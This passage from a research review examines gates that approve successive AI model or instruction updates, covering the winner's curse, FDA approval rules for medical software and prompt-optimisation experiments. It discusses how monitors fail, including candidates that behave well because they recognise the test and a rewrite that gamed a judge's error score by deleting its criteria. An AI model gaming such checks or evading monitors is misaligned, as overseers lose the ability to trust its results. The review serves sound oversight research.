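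*Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues, 2026) comes close to a direct test, because its candidates were whole models with altered weights. The researchers scored 200 variants of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 200 school mathematics problems, then tested every variant on two held-out sets. Over the lower three quarters of the range, all three scores rose together. Above that, the score on the 200 problems used for selection climbed from about 80% to 88%, while the held-out scores stayed at about 79% and 68%.

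At the top of the range, the selection score was about eight points above the held-out score on problems from the same pool. The winner's curse formula predicts nearly the same gap. A model that gets about 79% of problems right has a standard error of 2.9 points on 200 problems. If the models' errors were independent, the luckiest of 200 equally good models would score 2.75 standard errors too high, or about eight points.

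On a harder set of problems, more selection may have made the chosen model worse. Increasing the number of random variants from 200 to 1,000 raised the winner's average score on the selection problems from 61.8% to 63.3% but lowered its test accuracy from 41.8% to 39.8%, below the unaltered model's 41.0%. Results varied by two or three points between runs, so the decline could be due to chance. On other tasks, the larger search usually helped. Cendra and colleagues suggest that extra search helps only if there are better models close to the original, and otherwise just fits the selection problems. Their monitor measured accuracy, though, and its errors were largely due to chance, unlike a misalignment monitor's blind spots.

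A developer who retries until a candidate passes accepts the first one that passes, not the highest-scoring one, so the curve of Gao and colleagues does not apply directly. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves the general rule behind MacDermott's 50%. If attempts are independent, the chance that the accepted candidate is bad equals the fraction of all attempts that are bad but pass, divided by the fraction that pass.

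Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, nevertheless found that repeated retries can be harmful. They had language models write programs until one passed a benchmark's standard tests, and used a much more thorough set of tests to judge whether the programs were correct. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the standard tests but failed the thorough ones, and many of these models could not match a single attempt by a sufficiently strong model, even with unlimited retries.

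The researchers then gave a correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each false pass. Even with no limit on computation, the best maximum number of attempts was often below ten, and for weak models with a high penalty it was sometimes zero. Tasks that need many attempts tend to be hard, and a larger share of the passes on hard tasks is false. For the same reason, a pass that follows a long run of failed training ideas is more suspect.

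In best-of-n sampling, the model that writes the answers stays the same, whereas each accepted update changes the model that the next update starts from. Selection can therefore build up over many rounds and become strong even when n is small. Keeping the best of ten candidates in each of ten rounds applies up to 14.0 nats of selection, compared with 3.6 for choosing the best of 100 candidates at once. A single choice would need more than three million candidates to reach 14 nats. As updates accumulate, the monitor must also judge models that are less and less like those its builders used.

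Replacing the monitor as the model changes should help. Under Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, training a fresh reward model in each of k rounds raises the final gold score by βd ln k, assuming the coefficients stay constant and the distances add across rounds. The fresh models reduce the fading that β describes, but not the ordinary regression to the mean that affects α.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi ran four such rounds on a small language model, using a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). Overoptimisation generally decreased from round to round. The most reliable method was to train each reward model on all the preference data so far and restart the language model from its original version. When each round instead started from the previous round's language model, that model did not recover from early overoptimisation,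 and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds.

That is evidence for retrying from a clean starting point instead of chaining attempts, and for rebuilding the monitor along the way. But Wolf and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which optimises much harder than a gate does. A gate may take many more rounds to cause the same damage, and a developer who keeps old versions can always return to one.

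**Scoring a whole model.** A reward model scores one answer at a time, and best-of-n picks an answer separately for each prompt, so a single large scoring error can decide the result, as it did with the tornado answer. A monitor that counts failures over 200 questions is more robust, because one misjudged answer changes the failure rate by only half a percentage point. Large errors are therefore less likely to determine the choice of update than the choice of answer, provided no single answer can dominate the score.

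Averaging doesn't remove an error that recurs in every answer. If a monitor scores a cautious tone as honesty, an update that makes the model sound cautious everywhere will score higher on all 200 questions. The developer also chooses among updates only once. The smooth curves of Gao and colleagues show averages over many prompts, and the result of a single choice can be much better or worse than the average.

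The experiments with reward models also do not cover deception. Gao and colleagues say their models were not capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warn that their scaling laws may not hold for models that are. A gate for misalignment has to account for deliberate manipulation, since some of the candidates that most need rejecting may behave well because they recognise the test.

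## Simulations of rules for approving successive updates

Medical software is a simpler case than misalignment, because a program that looks for blocked blood vessels in brain scans does not behave differently when it is being tested. Manufacturers want to keep retraining such programs on data from new patients, but any new version may be worse than the last. In 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved only "locked" algorithms and reviewed each update separately. It then proposed that manufacturers could agree with it in advance on a procedure for judging updates, and release every update that passed, without further review. The proposal did not specify what rule the procedure should use.

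In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated six possible rules for approving updates to an imaginary device that sorts patients into ill and healthy. They measured its quality by sensitivity, the share of ill patients it flags, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update is acceptable compared with an earlier version if it is better on at least one measure and no more than 0.05 worse on the other. The margin allows for useful changes, which often make one measure slightly worse. Four of the rules approve an update only when data from new patients give strong statistical evidence that it is acceptable. These four differ in which earlier versions they use for comparison.

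| Rule | Compares each update with |
|---|---|
| Blind | Nothing (approves every update) |
| Fixed | Nothing (approves no updates) |
| Reset | The latest approved version |
| Baseline | The first version |
| BAC | Every version approved so far |
| BABR | Every version approved so far, with a more generous error allowance |

BAC stands for "bad approval count" and BABR for "bad approval and benchmark ratios". A bad approval is a false pass in the broad sense that the update is unacceptable compared with at least one version the rule approved earlier.

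### Bio-creep

In drug development, a trial may only have to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. If each new drug then becomes the standard for the next trial, quality can decline a little at a time, which statisticians call bio-creep. Reset allows the same gradual decline in software.

To provoke it, Feng and colleagues had the manufacturer propose updates that each lost 0.025 on one measure and gained 0.0125 on the other, alternating which measure lost. Each update is acceptable compared with the version just before it. But after two approvals, the device is 0.0125 worse on both measures, and after 40 it is 0.25 worse. A device that started at 0.79 would then be at 0.54, barely better than tossing a coin.

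In Hu and Tang's chain of harmful updates, the model got worse because chance errors let bad candidates through. Here, Reset can ruin the device even if all 40 of its decisions are correct by its own standard.

Each of the simulation's 50 runs lasted 200 time steps. Reset approved only about nine updates per run, because it takes a lot of data to prove a gain of 0.0125, but these updates lowered sensitivity from 0.788 to 0.715. The table shows these results and those of a second simulation, in which the proposed models improved for 15 steps and then alternately got worse and better, ten steps at a time. "Bad approvals" is the average number in the worst 15-step window. Specificity was within 0.005 of sensitivity in every case.

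| Rule | Bad approvals, steady decline | Final sensitivity | Bad approvals, ups and downs | Final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | not reported | no better than chance | 15.00 | 0.711 |
| Fixed | 0 | 0.788 | 0 | 0.697 |
| Reset | 1.18 | 0.715 | 0.02 | 0.801 |
| Baseline | 0.06 | 0.779 | 6.30 | 0.749 |
| BAC | 0 | 0.778 | 0 | 0.799 |
| BABR | 0 | 0.777 | 0 | 0.799 |

BAC and BABR stop the steady decline because the second update in the chain is worse than the original on both measures and fails the comparison with it. More generally, an update has to come within 0.05 of every earlier approved version on every measure. Statistical errors aside, no measure can therefore fall more than 0.05 below the best level any approved version reached, no matter how many updates follow.

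Baseline also did well against the steady decline, because there the original was the best version. But it doesn't protect later improvements. In the second simulation, the original had a sensitivity of only 0.697. Once the device had improved to about 0.80, an update could lose most of that gain and still beat the original. Baseline approved about 42 updates, good and bad, and the device's accuracy rose and fell with the proposals.

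Reset did as well as any rule in the second simulation, presumably because the worsening proposals scored lower on both measures at once and so failed even a comparison with the latest version. A developer who had tested Reset only against such proposals would have thought it safe.

The FDA now allows roughly what it proposed in 2019. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), it reviews a plan for future changes together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission for each. The December 2024 version of the guidance recommends testing each modified device against both the original and the last modified version. If a manufacturer compared updates with only those two, a device that had improved could still gradually decline to its original level of performance.

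### Error budgets

Even a rule that uses the right comparisons makes some mistakes. These accumulate when a developer keeps retesting a bad model, and Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026) point out in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* that they also accumulate over a long series of updates. If every update is bad and has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 51% after 14 updates and 92% after 50.

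BAC deals with this by limiting the sum of the error rates of the gate's tests within a moving window. In the simulations, the window was 15 steps long and the limit was 0.2, so the expected number of bad approvals in the window was also at most 0.2. Each test counts towards the limit until it drops out of the window. If 15 tests shared the 0.2 equally, each could have an error rate of about 1.3%, instead of the 5% that Reset and Baseline use.

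The window is a compromise, because a budget that had to last for ever would never refill, and the tests would become stricter until hardly anything passed. BABR restores some of the budget when the gate finds a version that is clearly better than the previous benchmark, so it tolerates an occasional bad approval as long as the device is improving overall.

Budgets slow down good updates too. In one simulation, every proposal was 4 percentage points better than the current version on both measures. Average sensitivity over the 20 steps was 0.790 with Blind, 0.771 with Reset, 0.757 with BABR and 0.753 with BAC, against 0.682 if the device never changed. In another, the manufacturer retrained the same model on more and more data. Blind averaged 0.922 and BAC 0.825, but all the rules that allowed updates finished at about 0.95. When proposals are good, a strict gate mostly delays improvement.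 The robot simulation by Ma and Wu, in which accepting every update beat both gates, fits this pattern.

Feng and colleagues concluded that their rules could not control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggested that human experts could do a thorough review every couple of years and use the automatic rule for the updates in between.

Sun and colleagues use an error budget that covers an unlimited number of updates. They study AI agents that analyse data and decide, for example, whether a generic drug is equivalent to the original. They want to control how often an agent reports an effect that is not there. Before each update, a validator runs the new version on freshly simulated data sets with no real effect. Update number r gets an error allowance proportional to 1/r². The allowances for infinitely many updates have a finite total because 1 + 1/4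 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6.

With a lifetime risk of 0.5%, the first update gets an allowance of about 0.3%, the tenth 0.003% and the hundredth 0.00003%. However, the number of simulated data sets needed to pass a good update grows only with the logarithm of the update's number, r. Generating the extra data by computer takes little computation, but collecting it for a medical device means waiting for patients.

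In the experiments, a language model proposed ten updates in a row to each of two agents, with a target of at most 5% false findings. Without a check, the agents' rates of false findings reached 9.8% and 18.3%. With the budget, the rates stayed at or below 4.5%, and the agents were 82% and 96% as able to detect real effects as they would have been with an ideal choice of updates. The guarantee covers only the kinds of data that the validator simulates.

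### How a one-bit verdict leaks the test

BAC and BABR need data from new patients for every test. Medical data with reliable diagnoses are expensive, so developers are tempted to use the same test set repeatedly. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, asked what happens if the developer sees only one bit after each test, approved or not approved. (Organisers of machine learning competitions can limit leakage in a similar way with the Ladder method, which reports scores only coarsely.)

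A developer can learn from the gate's decisions even though each one gives only a single bit of information, approve or reject. The developer changes one number in the model and submits it. If the gate approves the change, the developer moves the number further in the same direction, and if not, tries the opposite direction. After enough submissions, the model fits the peculiarities of the patients in the test set.

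Feng and colleagues simulated this developer, with a test set of 100 patients and 50 submissions. They started from the best possible model, so every change was bad. They measured quality by the AUC, the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a random ill patient than to a random healthy one. A naive gate that allowed each test a 10% error rate approved at least one bad update in 75% of runs. By the end, its tests indicated that the AUC had risen by at least 0.02, when on average it had fallen by 0.025.

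To correct for this, one has to count every update that the developer might have submitted. The first submission does not depend on any verdict. The second can take two forms, depending on whether the first passed. The third can take four, because there are four possible histories, and so on. T tests therefore define a branching tree with

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(T−1) = 2^T − 1

possible hypotheses, which is 1,023 for ten tests. The developer follows only one path through the tree, but nobody knows in advance which one.

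The simplest remedy is a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of hypotheses. If the chance of any false pass must stay below 10% over ten tests, each hypothesis is allowed an error rate of about 0.01%, compared with 1% if the developer had fixed all ten updates in advance. The table shows how large an apparent improvement must be, in standard errors, for the gate to accept it.

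| Tests | Hypotheses in the tree | Needed if all updates are fixed in advance | Needed if updates can depend on verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| 50 | about 10¹⁵ | 2.9 | 8.2 |

For ten tests, a gate would need about two and a half times as many patients to have the same 50% chance of detecting an improvement. The figure for 20 tests is close to 5.3σ, the upper limit that Russo and Zou's theorem sets on the bias after 20 verdicts, because both calculations count the same million or so histories.

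Bonferroni is stricter than necessary if many of the updates are good. The budget limits the chance of making even one false approval. If the gate approves a good update, it has made no mistake, so the allowance for that test is still available. If it approves a bad one, the false approval has already happened, and a more lenient test later cannot make the outcome worse by this standard. After any approval, the gate can therefore pass that test's allowance on to the next test. Statisticians call this alpha-recycling.

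With two tests and a 10% budget, the tree has three hypotheses, and each starts with 3.3%. If the gate approves the first update, it can test the second at 6.7%; otherwise, it tests the second at 3.3%. A confident developer could instead assign the entire 10% to the first test. Each later update would then also be tested at 10%, until a refusal used up the budget. Recycling the budget after approvals therefore helps good proposers far more than bad ones.

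Two further methods use the similarity between successive versions of a model, which tend to make the same errors on a shared test set. One adjusts for the overlap among the updates submitted since the last approval. The other requires the developer to write an updating plan in advance, and applies a smaller correction when the actual updates stay close to it.

In a second simulation, an honest developer kept retraining a model as new data arrived and could submit up to 15 versions to a test set of 800 patients. On average, plain Bonferroni approved two versions, recycling approved 4.5, and the two methods that also used similarity approved 5 and 5.5. The final AUC was 0.75 with Bonferroni and 0.80 with the best method. All four methods kept the false approval rate at or below 10% against the cheating developer. The methods ranked in the same order on real intensive-care records, where the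 task was to predict dangerous drops in blood pressure, but the differences were smaller.

### What the guarantees leave out

The proofs hold whatever the proposer submits, including deliberately harmful updates. Each simulation, however, uses a proposer that follows a simple script, such as steady decline or retraining on more data. The guarantees against false passes should therefore generalise to other proposers better than the figures for how many good updates are approved.

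The guarantees also hold only if the test data represent the patients the device will be used on. Feng and colleagues deliberately broke this condition with updates that were worse on average but better at certain times. BAC approved some of them when they happened to look good, and final sensitivity fell to 0.633, compared with 0.773 for a device that never changed. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) proposes a gate that learns how readily to approve updates and can have the device decline to make a prediction, for a fixed penalty. This limits the average loss if the patient population changes gradually, but not if it changes abruptly.

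For misalignment, the most important assumption is that the gate measures the quality that matters. In these simulations it does, apart from sampling error. Suppose instead that each update raises sensitivity by 0.02 for 95% of patients but lowers it by 0.10 for the other 5%. Overall sensitivity rises by 0.014 per update, so after five updates it is 0.07 higher, while sensitivity for the 5% has fallen by 0.50. If specificity stays the same, each update is acceptable compared with every earlier version, so BAC can approve all five with a bad approval count of zero.

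Manufacturers can measure sensitivity separately for the minority, an option Feng and colleagues mention, but only if someone thinks of the minority first and has reliable diagnoses for them. Such diagnoses are not always available, even in medicine. With a blood test meant to detect cancer early, doctors cannot establish for every patient whether cancer is present, and the test result itself may change what patients and doctors do next. Developers checking for misalignment have even less reliable information about whether it is present. An error budget limits how often an update passes by luck when the monitor would have failed it with unlimited data, but it has no effect on updates that would pass even then.

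## Experiments with agents that keep changes which score better

The proposers in those medical simulations followed scripts. In several experiments from 2026, the proposers are language models that rewrite their own instructions, and a gate keeps the changes that score better. Testing new instructions takes little compute, so researchers can also measure a change on questions the gate never uses.

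Hu and Tang, whose formulas for the winner's curse appeared earlier, ran the most thorough of these experiments. Models from the open-weight Qwen family solved tasks under a written instruction and also rewrote that instruction. The first instruction was a single sentence, such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 generations, the model saw the current instruction and four questions it had got wrong, and wrote four new versions. A greedy gate scored the new versions on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 items and adopted the best one if it beat the current instruction. The gate reused the same items in every generation, as most such systems do. Hu and Tang then measured real accuracy on 600 held-out items.

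The experiments used three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting customer messages to a bank into 77 types (Banking77), and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

### Shared and individual errors

When a gate compares several candidates with one incumbent, each measured gain has three parts:

measured gain = true gain + shared error + individual error

The shared error, which comes from the incumbent and the choice of items, can determine whether any candidate passes but not which one wins. The individual error is the luck of one particular rewrite, and it causes the winner's curse.

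Hu and Tang estimate both parts of the error from item-by-item results. Individual error is larger when two candidates differ more often in which items they get right, and total error is larger when candidates differ more often from the incumbent. In their runs, individual error made up 44 to 60% of the total error variance.

The size of these errors determines how often a bad change gets through. Suppose every rewrite lowers true accuracy by 5 points and changes the result on about 10% of items, and half of the error variance is shared. With 16 items, the total error has a standard deviation of about 8 points. If the gate used new items each time and tested one candidate per generation, it would accept a harmful rewrite in 26% of generations. With four candidates, it would do so in 54%, and the model would lose an average of 2.7 points per generation, even though every accepted rewrite would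 be measured as a gain. With 256 items and four candidates, the acceptance rate would fall to 2% and the loss to 0.1 points per generation.

### What happened to real accuracy

The assumption that most proposals are harmful proved realistic. In one set of runs, Hu and Tang scored every candidate, including the rejected ones, on held-out items. On TREC, 75 to 100% of the first rewrites improved on the one-sentence start. After the first generation, only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on their incumbent, depending on the model and task, and the average rewrite lowered the score by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Stronger proposers made little difference.

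With 16 items, the winner's real lead over the average of its generation was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead. The normal model predicted this share with an average error of 6 percentage points, which fell to 3 when the researchers replaced the model's bell curve with the actual distribution of effects.

For the main study, Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses before the first run and used eight runs per condition. The table shows the results for the greedy gate, in percentage points. "Excess" is the final score on the selection set minus held-out accuracy.

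| Model size and task | Real gain, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items | Excess, 16 items | Excess, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7 billion, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5 billion, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5 billion, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

The best-supported prediction was that a larger selection set would shrink the excess. The excess fell from 13–20 points to 1–5, although the result for Banking77 narrowly missed statistical significance.

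The other predictions were less accurate. Hu and Tang expected larger selection sets to produce better instructions. Larger sets did so on TREC, but on GSM8K the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Hu and Tang also expected the greedy gate to damage the model on Banking77, where earlier exploratory runs with 16 items had lost 5.4 points. The eight new runs lost 0.6 points on average, and only four of them lost any, while the runs' scores on the selection set rose by 12.5 points. Two hypotheses that more careful gates would beat the greedy one also failed.

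Selection on a small set therefore made the developer's information much worse, but it seldom made the model much worse than it was at the start. The theory for fresh items suggests a worse outcome, and reusing the same items may partly explain the difference.

### Lock-in

As mentioned earlier, an incumbent that was lucky on reused items may become harder to beat, an effect Hu and Tang call lock-in. Suppose an incumbent has a true accuracy of 70% but scores 80% on the selection set. A candidate with a true accuracy of 75% and average luck scores 75%, so the gate rejects it. The effect is weaker if the candidate inherits the incumbent's luck, which is likely when a rewrite leaves most answers unchanged.

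The data fit this account but don't prove it. With 16 items, the incumbent's score was inflated by about 8 points over the first three generations and by about 14 in the second half of the run, so most of the inflation arrived early. For changes accepted in the first generation, the measured gains were too high by 9.1 points on average. The formula predicts 9.0, though it was several points off for individual tasks. For changes accepted later, against an incumbent that had already been selected on the same items, the measured gains were too high by only 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 predicted by the formula for fresh items.

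It is less clear whether lock-in blocks real improvements. In the runs where Hu and Tang scored every candidate, the share that beat the incumbent on the reused items fell from 61% in the first generation to 1.7% in the last ten. The share that scored better on held-out items fell only to 16%, so the gate may have been missing many good candidates, but nearly all of these apparent improvements were smaller than 1.8 points, about the margin of error of the held-out measurement. The share that improved by more than that fell to 2.3%, close to the gate's 1.7%.

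Lock-in can be useful when most proposals are harmful. In an exploratory comparison on TREC, Hu and Tang drew 64 new items in each generation instead of reusing the same ones. Over three runs, the gate accepted 33 changes with new items, compared with 16 with reused items. A larger share of the accepted changes was harmful (39% against 25%), and the final gain was smaller (14.4 points against 21.3). The comparison is small, and the runs with new items also had fewer usable candidates per generation.

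For a misalignment monitor, the effect of a lucky score would depend on the kind of gate. If each candidate has to beat the current model's score, a bad model that passed by luck is hard to replace, because better models with accurate scores lose to it. A gate with a fixed threshold does not have this problem.

### Two automatic prompt optimisers

Developers already use tools that search for better instructions in this way. Hu and Tang tested two of them, GEPA and MIPROv2. GEPA has a language model study failed examples and rewrite the instruction. It builds up a pool of versions, reusing the same validation set throughout, and returns the version that scores best on that set. MIPROv2 writes a batch of instructions at the start, then uses validation scores to search among them. The table compares the gain in validation score with the real gain on held-out items, in points, averaged over five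 runs.

| Optimiser and task | Reported, 16 items | Real, 16 items | Reported, 256 items | Real, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

On TREC, GEPA's reported gain with 16 validation items was twice the real gain. Of the 19.6 points of exaggeration, about 14 came from the inflated score of the winning version. The other 5.5 came from the starting instruction, which happened to score below its true accuracy on those small validation sets. The reported gain is the winning version's score minus the starting instruction's score, so a starting score that is too low by chance also exaggerates the gain.

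GEPA's real gains did not depend on the size of the validation set. All runs in the table had a budget of 1,000 evaluations, so a smaller set allowed about ten times as many rewrites, and the extra search seems to have made up for the noisier scores. MIPROv2 chose from almost the same instructions with either set, and on TREC it did twice as well with the larger one. A developer who only wants a better instruction may therefore lose nothing by testing many candidates on a few items, but would learn very little from the winning score about how good the result is, which anyone checking for misalignment needs to know.

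The exaggeration is proportionally largest when there is little left to improve. When GEPA with 16 items started from the best instruction of an earlier run, the reported gains were 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. Hu and Tang's own loop gave similar results with a newer model and a competent starting instruction. The reported gains were 14.8 points on TREC, where real accuracy fell by 1.5 points, and 11.7 points on Banking77, where real accuracy rose by 0.2 points.

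### Do stricter gates help?

A greedy gate can accept too many candidates that score well by luck, so Hu and Tang tried three gates that demand better evidence. The first used a standard significance test at the 5% level. The second chose the best candidate on half of the items and accepted it only if it also beat the incumbent on the other half. The third shrank the measured gains, using a prior from a pilot study. The table covers all 32 runs of each gate with 16 items, and counts a change as harmful if it lowered held-out accuracy at all.

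| Gate | Changes accepted | Harmful changes | Average real gain over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 69 | 19 | 7.2 points |
| Shrinkage with a pilot prior | 50 | 15 | 5.0 points |
| Confirmation on the other half | 31 | 5 | 5.6 points |
| Significance test | 3 | 0 | 2.0 points |

None of the stricter gates beat the greedy one over whole runs. The differences for shrinkage and confirmation could be due to chance, but the data make a substantial benefit from shrinkage unlikely. The significance test clearly rejected real improvements. On TREC, the early rewrites improved the score by many points, but 16 items were too few to establish that.

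The same rules had looked better when Hu and Tang tested them one decision at a time, using each gate to judge candidates from earlier runs on fresh items. With 16 items, the average greedy decision lowered accuracy by 0.47 points, while the average shrinkage decision raised it by 0.28. Shrinkage did better mainly because it accepted only 8% of candidates, compared with 44% for the greedy gate, and more than half of the changes it accepted were still harmful. In a complete run, lock-in may already make a greedy gate reject most later candidates, so a stricter rule would have less harm to prevent.

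In the table, the significance test and the confirmation step both let through far fewer harmful changes, though they also reject more improvements. That is a poor trade-off for an ordinary product, but a developer screening for misalignment might gladly accept it as protection against errors due to chance.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about strict gates. The PACE test works like a series of bets, starting with one unit of imaginary money. It ignores every item on which the candidate and the incumbent are both right or both wrong. On each remaining item, it bets half of its current money on the candidate. The total grows by half if the candidate got the item right and shrinks by half if the incumbent did. The gate accepts the candidate once the total reaches 20 units.

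If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are at best fair, so the expected total never exceeds 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching 20 is then at most one in 20. This holds no matter when the test stops, so the gate can stop early when the evidence is clear. It takes eight wins in a row to pass 20, since 1.5⁷ is about 17.1 and 1.5⁸ is about 25.6.

ZayxShawn tested the rule on small Qwen models that edited their own instructions. The gate used 40 items, and the results were checked on 120 separate items. In one experiment, the starting instruction contained a deliberately harmful sentence, so removing it would bring a large, known improvement. The greedy gate accepted about three edits per run, of which 30 to 42% brought no improvement on the separate items. PACE accepted only the real improvement. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, both gates gained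 57 points. With 3 billion parameters, PACE gained 74 points and the greedy gate averaged 54, varying widely between runs.

In another experiment, no large improvement was available and the model's answers varied at random. The greedy gate accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72 to 100% of these acceptances were false. The smallest model lost 4.9 points as a result. PACE accepted fewer than one edit per run and kept accuracy about the same. In both experiments, an ordinary significance test on a fixed number of items did about as well as PACE, so the benefit came mostly from requiring evidence, not from the betting method.

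PACE's guarantee applies to one candidate at a time, so 100 useless candidates could still lead to up to five false acceptances on average. PACE can also miss small gains. When ZayxShawn planted a milder fault, worth 18 points, PACE recovered 14 points and the greedy gate recovered all 18.

*SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable results. Its gate accepts or rejects edits to a "skill document", a file of working instructions for an AI agent. It counts the items an edit fixes (wins) and those it breaks (regressions). An edit can pass only if its wins outweigh its regressions, which can be given extra weight; the balance is unlikely to be due to chance under an exact test; and the edit breaks no more than a set share of the items the agent already solved.

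An edit with five wins and three regressions would pass a greedy gate, because the agent solves two more items than before. But if each changed item were equally likely to be a win or a regression, at least five wins out of eight would happen 36% of the time, so SAGE rejects the edit. Eight wins and no regressions would happen only 0.4% of the time, which is convincing evidence that the edit helps.

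Wang and colleagues compared SAGE with a greedy gate on five benchmarks and four language models, using the same method to propose edits for both. SAGE had the higher final score in all 20 combinations, by 8.7 points on average. It also reduced regressions in 19 of them, in one case from 42.8% of previously solved items to none. Comparing wins with regressions accounted for 6.2 of the 8.7 points, and adding the significance test accounted for the rest.

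### Where the studies disagree

In all three studies, greedy gates accepted many changes that didn't help. The results conflict on whether a stricter gate leaves the developer with a better agent, probably in part because the experiments differed.

ZayxShawn's planted fault was so large that even a cautious test on 40 items could detect its removal. Hu and Tang's models had to find their own improvements, and the strict gates often had only 16 items. When Hu and Tang applied PACE's rule to single decisions, it gained only 0.02 points per decision with 16 items, because it hardly ever accepted a change. With 128 items it gained 0.43 points, slightly less than the greedy gate's 0.50.

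The greedy gates also accepted very different numbers of changes. Hu and Tang's accepted about two per run, compared with 13 to 21 in ZayxShawn's experiment with random answers. Hu and Tang scored each instruction once per run and stored the result, so a current instruction with a lucky score kept its advantage. An agent whose answers vary at random can lose a lucky score the next time it takes the test, which would weaken lock-in and leave more changes for a strict gate to reject. In their exploratory runs, Hu and Tang saw a decline like the one ZayxShawn reports, but it did not recur in the preregistered runs.

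SAGE's results are harder to reconcile with Hu and Tang's. The paper gives one final score per combination, without error bars or the scores from before any editing, so it is hard to tell how much SAGE improved the agents and how much it only prevented harmful edits. Edits accepted by the greedy gate that SAGE replaced had broken more than a quarter of the solved items on two of the benchmarks, and SAGE's advantage was largest on those two. A strict gate plausibly raises final quality when edits often break things that used to work. But Hu and Tang fixed their hypotheses in advance and ran each condition eight times, so their evidence on whether strict gates help in general is stronger.

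Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their test controls the error for one comparison, not for a series of comparisons that reuse the same items. Hu and Tang add that even this guarantee fails if the best of several candidates is chosen before it is tested.

### Items the gate never touches

Hu and Tang's most practical result is a way to measure progress with any gate. They set aside 64 items that the loop never used for selection. Near the end of the run, they scored the starting instruction and the incumbent on these items and took the difference as the gain. This required 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number that a loop with 16 items uses to score its candidates.

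Across 151 runs with 16 selection items, the loop's own report was too high by 10.8 points on average, with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 15.5 points. Scoring on the untouched items removed the average bias and reduced the typical error to 5.7 points. Shrinking the reported gains needs no extra items and also removed most of the average bias, but it left a typical error of 10.7 points, partly because it does not remove the shared error.

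An error of 5.7 points is still large when the average real gain in these runs was 6.2. With 128 untouched items, the error falls to 4.4 points, and Hu and Tang estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take several hundred items. The items also give an unbiased estimate only as long as no decision depends on them.

In *A Kinetic Theory of the Gated Self-Evolving LLM Agent*, Wang (2026) had a language model edit a shopping agent's library of small search skills. A gate accepted an edit only if it raised the average reward on 20 set-aside shopping tasks. Over six runs, the gate measured an average gain of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, but reward on 60 independent tasks fell by 0.049. Wang calls this state information exhaustion, meaning that the gate still registers improvements on its own tasks but they no longer correspond to improvements on other tasks.

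The result is weak evidence that the agent got worse, but better evidence that the reported gains failed to carry over. Rewards in these runs averaged roughly 0.2, and with so few tasks, chance alone could shift the independent figure by up to about 0.03 (one standard error). The two figures also measure different things, since the gate's figure is an average over accepted edits and the independent one describes the finished library.

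### From instructions to weights

A gate filters instructions and weight updates in the same way, so the formula for the winner's curse applies to both. But the candidates may differ, so the share of harmful proposals in these experiments may not hold for fine-tuning. Lock-in might also be weaker for weights, because a small update to the incumbent changes few answers, so the updated model's score benefits from most of the same luck.

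Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) give some direct evidence on weight updates in *Phantom Gains*. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own solutions for three rounds and gave an unchanged copy the same tests. Of 1,163 mathematics problems, many of them near the limit of the model's ability, fine-tuned versions lost the ability to solve 88 to 106, while the unchanged copy appeared to lose about eight. Training a model on its own work can therefore destroy existing skills, just as rewriting an instruction can. The study did not use a gate to accept or reject these updates, so it does not measure how selection would have changed the result.

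Xu and colleagues also tested the unchanged model twice on 200 problems, with one answer to each. The second time, it seemed to fail nine problems it had solved before and solve six it had failed. Most of these changes came from the way the server grouped requests, which slightly alters the model's calculations. The changes almost disappeared when the researchers took 128 answers per problem. A rule that limits regressions, as SAGE does, therefore needs a similar test on an unchanged model to show how many regressions come from noise.

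Another advantage of instructions is that people can find faults like the following by reading them, which they can't do with weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one language model rated code quality from 1 to 5 and another rewrote its instructions to bring the ratings closer to reference scores. One rewrite replaced all the rating criteria with a placeholder. The first model then stopped giving ratings, and the software filled in a 3 for each missing one. Because 3 was close to the average reference score, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the gate accepted the rewrite. A person who checked the result noticed that the criteria were missing.

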